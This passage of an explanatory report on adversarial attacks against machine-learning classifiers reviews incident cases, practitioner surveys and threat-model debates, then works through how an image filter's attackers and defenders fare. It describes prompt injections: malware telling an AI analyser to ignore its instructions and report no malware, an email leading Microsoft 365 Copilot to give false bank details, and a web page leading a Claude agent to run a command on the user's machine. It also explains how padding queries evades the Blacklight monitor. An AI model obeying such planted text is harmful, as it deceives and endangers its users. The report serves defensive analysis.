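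Neither case fits the usual definition of an adversarial example. The man in the wig was the person pictured on the licence, so the face comparison was correct, but the check on the licence itself failed. In the Chinese case, the service matched the victim's real face but failed to detect that no live person was in front of the camera. The fraudsters needed to know what the checks required, which any applicant could find out, but apparently nothing about the models. The evidence for the California case is unusually good because it ended in a criminal conviction.

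Other criminals can buy the tools they need. In October 2024, the security company Cato Networks reported that a tool was on sale that produces false identity documents and matching selfie videos. Its makers presumably had to study identity checks, but a buyer only has to run it.

The catalogue's only incident from 2026 involves copying a model. In February, Anthropic said that three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 accounts to send its Claude models 16 million queries, an average of about 670 per account, and had trained their own models on the answers. The aim was to reproduce Claude's abilities, not to fool a classifier. Still, if Anthropic is right, a well-funded organisation can use a method that needs millions of queries.

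### Messages to an AI reader the attacker cannot identify

In June 2025, the security company Check Point reported a piece of malware that contained a message to any AI model analysing it. The message asked the model to ignore its earlier instructions and report that it had found no malware. Security researchers use the term prompt injection for planting text in material that a language model will read, in the hope that the model will treat it as an instruction. A language model that decides whether a file is malicious is a classifier, so whoever planted the text changed the classifier's input in order to produce a wrong label.

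The message named no product, company or model. Nobody has identified the writer, but the wording suggests they expected some analysts to pass suspicious files to language models. They may not have known which models, or whether any would read this file. According to MITRE, the message did not work on the models Check Point tested. The malware also seemed unfinished, because it collected files from the computer but did not send them anywhere.

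This is the same strategy as scattering altered photographs on the web, and adding a few lines of text takes just as little effort. But the message can only work as intended on a model that follows written instructions, which a conventional malware classifier does not. The message may even make the file easier to catch, since a scanner can search for such wording.

Researchers who knew which AI system would read their text had more success. In August 2024, the security company Zenity sent an email that caused Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, to give false bank details in answer to a user's question. The researchers knew that Copilot indexes every email a user receives, including unopened ones, and they had refined the text by trial and error on a separate copy of Copilot. Copilot was not acting as a classifier here, but the example shows that attackers who know which product they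 are targeting can test their text on another copy of it first.

Attack text that names no product can also work. In May 2025, a researcher who publishes as Embrace the Red built a web page that addressed any computer visiting it. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude visited the page, followed its instructions, and ran a command on the user's machine. But the researcher had chosen which agent would visit, so the test does not measure how often such a page would work on whatever agent happened to arrive.

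Some scientific manuscripts contain hidden instructions to AI reviewers. The author knows the task, the format, the desired verdict and which journal or conference will receive the paper, but not whether a reviewer will use AI, or which model. However, the author can first give the manuscript to several popular assistants and see whether the instruction changes their reviews. If reviewers mostly use the same few assistants, this test covers most of the models likely to review the paper. The writer of the malware could have run similar tests on public language models.

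### Why the record is incomplete

Incident reports cover only attacks that somebody noticed, and people notice crude attacks more easily. If criminals carried out 100 attacks with visible alterations and 100 with nearly invisible ones, and defenders noticed 20% of the first group and 1% of the second, the record would contain 20 crude attacks and one subtle attack. MITRE's catalogue contains so few relevant incidents that the lack of gradient-based attacks could mean either that criminals don't use them or that defenders don't recognise them.

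Failed attacks are also missing, so nobody can calculate a success rate from these reports. When a filter stops an altered picture, the only trace may be a line in a log, and a research team whose demonstration fails has little to submit to a catalogue. MITRE's labels also don't cleanly separate crime from research. One of the 18 incidents is an outside researcher's discovery that a misconfigured server gave access to the private code of Clearview AI, a face recognition company.

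What the attacker knew is even harder to establish. Simple alterations do not prove that the attacker knew little about the detector, because someone with a complete copy of Yahoo's detector might still add random noise if that was quicker. The advertisers might also have tried many alterations on a real filter and posted only those that worked, so even simple-looking pictures could have depended on a lot of feedback.

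If noise chosen without any information about a filter gets a picture past it, then an attacker needs no knowledge of the filter to succeed, whatever the original advertiser knew. The tests on 250 ordinary pictures come close to showing that such noise works, although Yuan and colleagues chose the types of alteration after seeing what the advertisers used.

Defenders could learn more about their attackers by keeping the altered inputs. A company could search them for the patterns Zhao and colleagues found in transfer attacks, and might discover attacks that used a surrogate, including some its filter had missed.

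## Surveys of practitioners and how to assess the threat

Incident reports cannot show how much access attackers usually have, so it is useful to ask people who run classifiers how much access they give. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) asked 271 people who work with AI in industry about this in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*. They recruited participants between April and July 2023 through social media, personal contacts and online communities for AI developers, and excluded people who only used tools like ChatGPT. The survey was anonymous and unpaid. About half of the respondents (51.7%) had models in production, and about three quarters worked for companies based in Europe or North America. Each answered about one project of their choice.

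### What outsiders can reach

| Part of the system | Open to outsiders | Not open |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 39.5% | 48.1% |
| Outputs | 49.1% | 37.0% |
| Parameters | 7.7% | 75.5% |
| Training data | 6.6% | 71.6% |

The rows do not add up to 100%, presumably because some respondents skipped questions. The most common combination was access to both queries and outputs (32.8%), followed by access to neither (25.1%). In 7.4% of cases, outsiders could submit inputs but not see the results, so an attacker would have to rely on transfer.

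Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers often assume more generous access than attackers would really get. Their figures support this well for white-box attacks, because outsiders could both query the model and see its parameters in only 4.1% of cases. The evidence on the number of queries is weaker. The table compares the respondents' limits with the needs of 11 black-box attacks from an earlier review:

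| Queries | Respondents who allow this many | Attacks that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Under 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| Over 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |

Most of the attacks need a number of queries in a range that few respondents chose. But an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on a model that allows a million, so the last three rows can be added together, for a total of 24.1% of respondents. Grosse and colleagues calculate that an attack that needs fewer than 100 queries could target between 28.8% and 44.4% of the models.

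The figure in the "none" row may also be too high, because the question asked how many outputs an outsider could obtain over the model's lifetime, and the lowest answer on the printed questionnaire is "fewer than 10".

Closed training data may still come from public sources. Among respondents who kept their data closed, 47.1% used no public data, but 17.4% took more than half of it from public sources such as the internet. An attacker could collect similar data from the same places. Of all respondents, 48.1% fine-tuned a model that somebody else had trained, meaning they trained it further on their own data. The survey had no question about whether outsiders could identify that model.

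More than half of the respondents worked with inputs of only 10 to 1,000 values, and few used large photograph collections like ImageNet. The experiments on ImageNet may therefore provide little evidence about the typical classifier in industry.

### What self-reports can establish

These answers are good evidence of the access developers think they give, but attackers may have more. Proofpoint's testers, for example, read the filter's scores in email headers, a channel developers could easily forget when filling in a questionnaire. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that the survey covers only channels practitioners know about and that the real threat may be greater. They also counted clients as insiders, along with employees, so an attacker who opens a customer account may have access that the table leaves out.

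The survey gives a project with ten users the same weight as one with a billion. Grosse and colleagues put the margin of error at about six percentage points, but that figure assumes a random sample, and they recruited respondents through social networks. They also asked respondents how likely they were to notice an attack, but the answers clustered around the middle of the scale and were too uninformative to use. The survey therefore cannot fill the gaps in the incident record.

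Earlier surveys summarised by Apruzzese and colleagues found that practitioners treat attacks on machine learning as a low priority. Grosse and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because outsiders have so little access. If so, the low priority is reasonable as long as access stays low. Respondents who knew more about AI security did not give outsiders measurably less access, which suggests that other factors, such as the business model, determine how open a classifier is. A new product could then open a model to the public without anyone reconsidering the model's security.

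### The case for assuming full knowledge

Although few outsiders have white-box access, researchers usually test defences against attackers who know everything. The reasoning comes from cryptography, where Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works, so that only the key has to be secret. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder applied the rule to computer systems in 1975 and called it "open design".

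There are practical reasons for the rule. Builders, operators and former employees know the design, as does anyone who captures a device and takes it apart. A leaked design can take years to replace, while a new key can be issued in minutes. Defenders can also test how their own system behaves, but they can't test what an attacker doesn't know.

Classifiers leak in all these ways, as the models extracted from phones illustrate. Some defences also look strong only because nobody has attacked them properly. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year, and circumvented seven. They found that some relied on an effect like the gradient masking described earlier, and developed three techniques for attacking these. Anyone who had tested these defences only with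 existing attacks would have overestimated them.

A classifier also has nothing that works like a cipher key. Its parameters are secret and developers can replace them, but adversarial examples made on a surrogate with entirely different parameters often work on the target, whereas decrypting with an AES key that has one wrong bit produces gibberish. Every answer to a query also reveals something about the parameters, while a good cipher reveals practically nothing about its key. Retraining a model therefore protects it much less than changing the key protects a cipher. The scrambling defence that Nasr and colleagues built for Gmail does add a real key.

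### The case for planning around likely attackers

Critics of this practice accept that the worst case is possible, but think it is a poor guide to what most companies should do. Apruzzese and colleagues recommend that a threat model cover every component of a system and estimate costs for both attacker and defender. They also want companies and universities to cooperate more closely, and more researchers to publish their code without fear of blame for mistakes. They reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from four security conferences, and found that 27% did not mention cost and only 20% included experiments on real systems.

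Apruzzese and colleagues reproduce a 2022 online exchange in which Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued that most published attacks would fail if criminals used them at scale. He said Sophos analysts would notice the pattern within hours and block it. Battista Biggio, who co-wrote the argument that every attacker knows something, replied that such attacks still expose weaknesses worth fixing. Apruzzese and colleagues think both were right, because Berlin had mass attacks in mind and researchers mostly study subtle ones.

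Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, turn the question of cost into a formula. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost by switching to a robust model, meaning one trained to resist adversarial examples. If all errors cost the same, the robust model breaks even when

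z = A × p.

For a model with 95% accuracy and attacks on 1% of inputs, z is 0.95 percentage points, so the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate. The formula assumes that every attack fools the ordinary model and that the robust model is as accurate on attacked inputs as on others. It also leaves out training costs, which Raff and colleagues say can be 100 to more than 1,000 times higher for a robust model.

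They consider white-box attacks impractical against most companies because anyone with that much access usually has easier options. For example, someone who can alter a patient's scan unnoticed could probably just alter the diagnosis in the medical record. They rate attacks with less knowledge as realistic but recommend trying cheaper measures first, such as requiring a credit card for access, having people check a random sample of decisions, and retraining the model regularly so prepared attacks stop working. They do recommend robust models for governments, banks and suppliers whose models other companies build on, and see few alternatives to robust models for products that users can take apart.

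This argument is weakest in its estimate of p. Raff and colleagues used their own judgement to set its value for each type of attack, and a company can't count attacks that it doesn't notice. Random checks help by putting an upper bound on how many attacks could be getting through, but only for the period checked. Attackers also respond to incentives, so p may rise once word spreads that a classifier is easy to fool.

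Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, complain that reviewers hold defences to a stricter standard than attacks. They examine a published attack on a hospital system that detects staff snooping in patient records. The attacker is a doctor or nurse who is assumed to have white-box access to the detector. They calculate that even with partial knowledge of the access log, this person would have to know roughly 24,700 of a week's requests, whereas a doctor who saw 20 patients every day would see about 140. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* makes a similar point about network intrusion detectors, which companies do not build for outsiders to query.

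Eykholt and colleagues compare classifiers with login pages. Nobody expects a password to withstand unlimited guesses, because the system locks the account after a few failures. Yet researchers routinely give attackers unlimited queries and dismiss defences that only slow an attack.

This comparison fits the open-design rule, because a lockout still works when everyone knows the limit. An anonymous reviewer of Apruzzese and colleagues' paper similarly accepted defences that hold against attackers who can only send queries, but not defences that work only because the attacker doesn't know what the defender is doing. Apruzzese and colleagues agreed that the distinction was legitimate, but replied that a defence against a likely attacker can be worth having even if an all-knowing attacker could beat it.

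The two sides mostly answer different questions. A test with full knowledge estimates how much damage an attacker could do if every secret leaked, while an assessment of likely attackers estimates what the company stands to lose this year. The attack-or-defence theorem lends some support to testing with full knowledge, but only when one party has far more resources than the other. A company needs both estimates if a leak is plausible and would be expensive.

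### An image filter and four attackers

The developers of a social platform might fine-tune a public image network to block explicit pictures automatically. An advertiser who wants to post explicit pictures that customers can still recognise may know a lot or a little about this filter.

The filter has only two labels, "allowed" and "blocked", so any error on an explicit picture gives the advertiser the result they want. But many of the success rates in earlier sections come from networks with a thousand labels, where confusing two breeds of dog can count as an error. Getting an explicit picture labelled "allowed" is probably harder, so those rates may overestimate how often attacks on this filter would succeed.

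**An advertiser who only posts images** never finds out what happened to them. The advertiser knows that the platform prohibits nudity, probably filters for it automatically, and accepts ordinary image files.

The experiments without queries and the illicit advertising in China suggest that some of this advertiser's altered pictures would get through. Hiding the model barely helps the platform, because the advertiser uses no information about it.

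The developers can train and test the filter on pictures with noise, blur, rotation and partial covering. They can also look at the accounts. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, the first three layers of Facebook's spam defence check whether the activity is automated, whether the account is genuine and whether it behaves like a spammer. A single spam post earns very little, so spammers have to post a lot, and these layers can detect that regardless of the pictures.

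**An advertiser who sees which pictures the filter accepts** has label-only access, as does anyone who can check whether their post is still up, though the answer may come late. The closest evidence is a test by Debenedetti and colleagues on a commercial detector of sexual images, which suggests that getting one picture through could use up about a dozen accounts.

Hiding the model's parameters does force this attacker to make more queries. Eykholt and colleagues attacked a network trained on CIFAR-10, limiting perturbations to 0.031. A white-box attack needed an average of 7 queries, and Square Attack, which uses only the model's scores, needed 63. For a network trained on adversarial examples, the averages were 21 and 72. An advertiser who sees only "allowed" or "blocked" would probably need more.

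Monitoring helps against this attacker because the queries resemble one another. Eykholt and colleagues used a detector called Blacklight, which compared each query with the previous 50. It caught Square Attack in 76 of 100 attempts on the ordinary network and 87 of 100 on the robust one. When the attacker sent 15 unrelated pictures between rounds, the detector still caught 81 attempts on the robust network. They report that the attack almost always succeeded with more than 35 unrelated pictures between rounds. A 15-round attack would then need roughly 500 extra queries, which would cost about 50 cents at the price for image services given earlier.

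The platform could store far more than 50 pictures and compare them across all accounts. In a test on more than 130,000 pictures and voice recordings from public collections, Blacklight raised no false alarms. But those collections probably contain few reposts, while people on a real platform constantly repost the same jokes and news photographs, which could trigger false alarms. The platform might do better to look for pictures that resemble ones it has recently blocked.

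It could also delay its decisions or vary its response, as Facebook does, so that the advertiser learns less from each post. Honest users would then find it harder to understand why a picture disappeared.

An advertiser may know the public base model because the developers named it in a talk or a job advertisement. The advertiser may also guess it, because networks trained on ImageNet are a common starting point, as Raff and colleagues point out. The advertiser can then use the base model as a surrogate to prepare pictures without posting anything.

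The closest evidence comes from the attacks on bird, car and aircraft classifiers that used ImageNet networks as surrogates, the best of which succeeded less than half the time. Raff and colleagues cite tests of attackers with imperfect knowledge in realistic settings, who succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for white-box attacks. They take this as reassuring. It is for a platform worried about one particular picture, but an advertiser with ten pictures and a 33% chance for each would get at least one through

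1 − 0.67¹⁰ ≈ 98%

of the time, if the results were independent.

Hiding the name of the base model does little to protect the platform, because the advertiser can attack several popular networks at once. The platform gains more by hiding the fine-tuned parameters, since a white-box attack would succeed far more often. The developers should also use the public base model to attack their own filter, as this advertiser would. If too many pictures get through, they can add a second classifier built on a different network. If they retrain from the same base model each time, the new filter may inherit the same weaknesses, so regular retraining probably helps less than Raff and colleagues' general advice suggests.

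**An advertiser may hold a copy of the filter**, perhaps because the platform put it in its phone app to warn users before they upload, or because someone stole it. The advertiser can then test changes to a picture without posting it, so the monitoring system receives only the finished version. This does not require gradients. Nasr and colleagues consider an attacker who makes random changes, tries them on the model and keeps the best, which anyone with a copy can do for as long as they like.

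Hiding the model no longer gains the platform anything against this advertiser, but it can still run a different filter on its own servers and keep checking how accounts behave. It can also train the filter on adversarial examples. In Eykholt and colleagues' white-box tests, this had the following effect on accuracy:

| Training | Ordinary pictures | Pictures under white-box attack |
|---|---|---|
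| Ordinary | 93.07% | 2.25% |
| On adversarial examples | 82.60% | 51.59% |

The robust network gains 49.34 percentage points on attacked pictures and loses 10.47 on all the others. With these measured values in place of Raff and colleagues' simplifying assumptions, robust training pays off when

p × 49.34 × (cost of a missed attack) > (1 − p) × 10.47 × (cost of an ordinary error).

If a missed attack does as much harm as an ordinary error, robust training is worthwhile only when attacks make up more than 17.5% of all uploads. If a missed attack does 100 times as much harm, the threshold falls to 0.21%, or about one upload in 470. These figures come from small pictures of animals and vehicles, so the developers would have to measure their own filter. They would also have to decide how much harm blocking an innocent picture does, since robust training would make that error more common.

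### What to record in place of "black-box"

Three of the four advertisers could count as black-box attackers under some published definition. The exception is the one who has the copy. Apruzzese and colleagues recommend dropping the "box" terms and describing the attacker's knowledge of each component as perfect, limited or zero. They also ask researchers to specify whether "access" means reading or changing something, and exactly what the system returns. They think a threat model should assume that the attacker is an expert in the general subject, such as web pages or malware.

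Suya and colleagues add the models and data that the attacker already has. The table combines these suggestions with Goodfellow's checklist and the four senses of location, and applies them to the advertiser who sees which pictures the filter accepts.

| What to record | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Goal and test of success | An explicit picture stays up, although the filter blocks the unaltered version |
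| Changes allowed | Anything that leaves the picture recognisable to customers |
| Task and labels | Known: explicit pictures, "allowed" or "blocked" |
| Architecture, parameters and base model | Unknown |
| Training data | Unknown, but similar pictures are easy to collect |
| Preprocessing and other components | Unknown at first; the attacker can work out common resizing and cropping settings, but not which layer blocked a post |
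| Queries | One per post; the platform restricts an account after seven violations |
| Feedback | Whether the post is up, sometimes after a delay |
| Location | Knows the upload page, but not the server or the model's place in the pipeline; no physical sensor involved |
| Models and data already held | Public image networks and a stock of explicit pictures |
| Costs | New accounts, working time and the risk of losing customers' contact details when an account closes |
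| Reason for each "unknown" | The filter runs only on the platform's servers, and the developers have not named the base model |
| What would change the assessment | A phone app that contains the filter, a leak, or an interface that returns scores |
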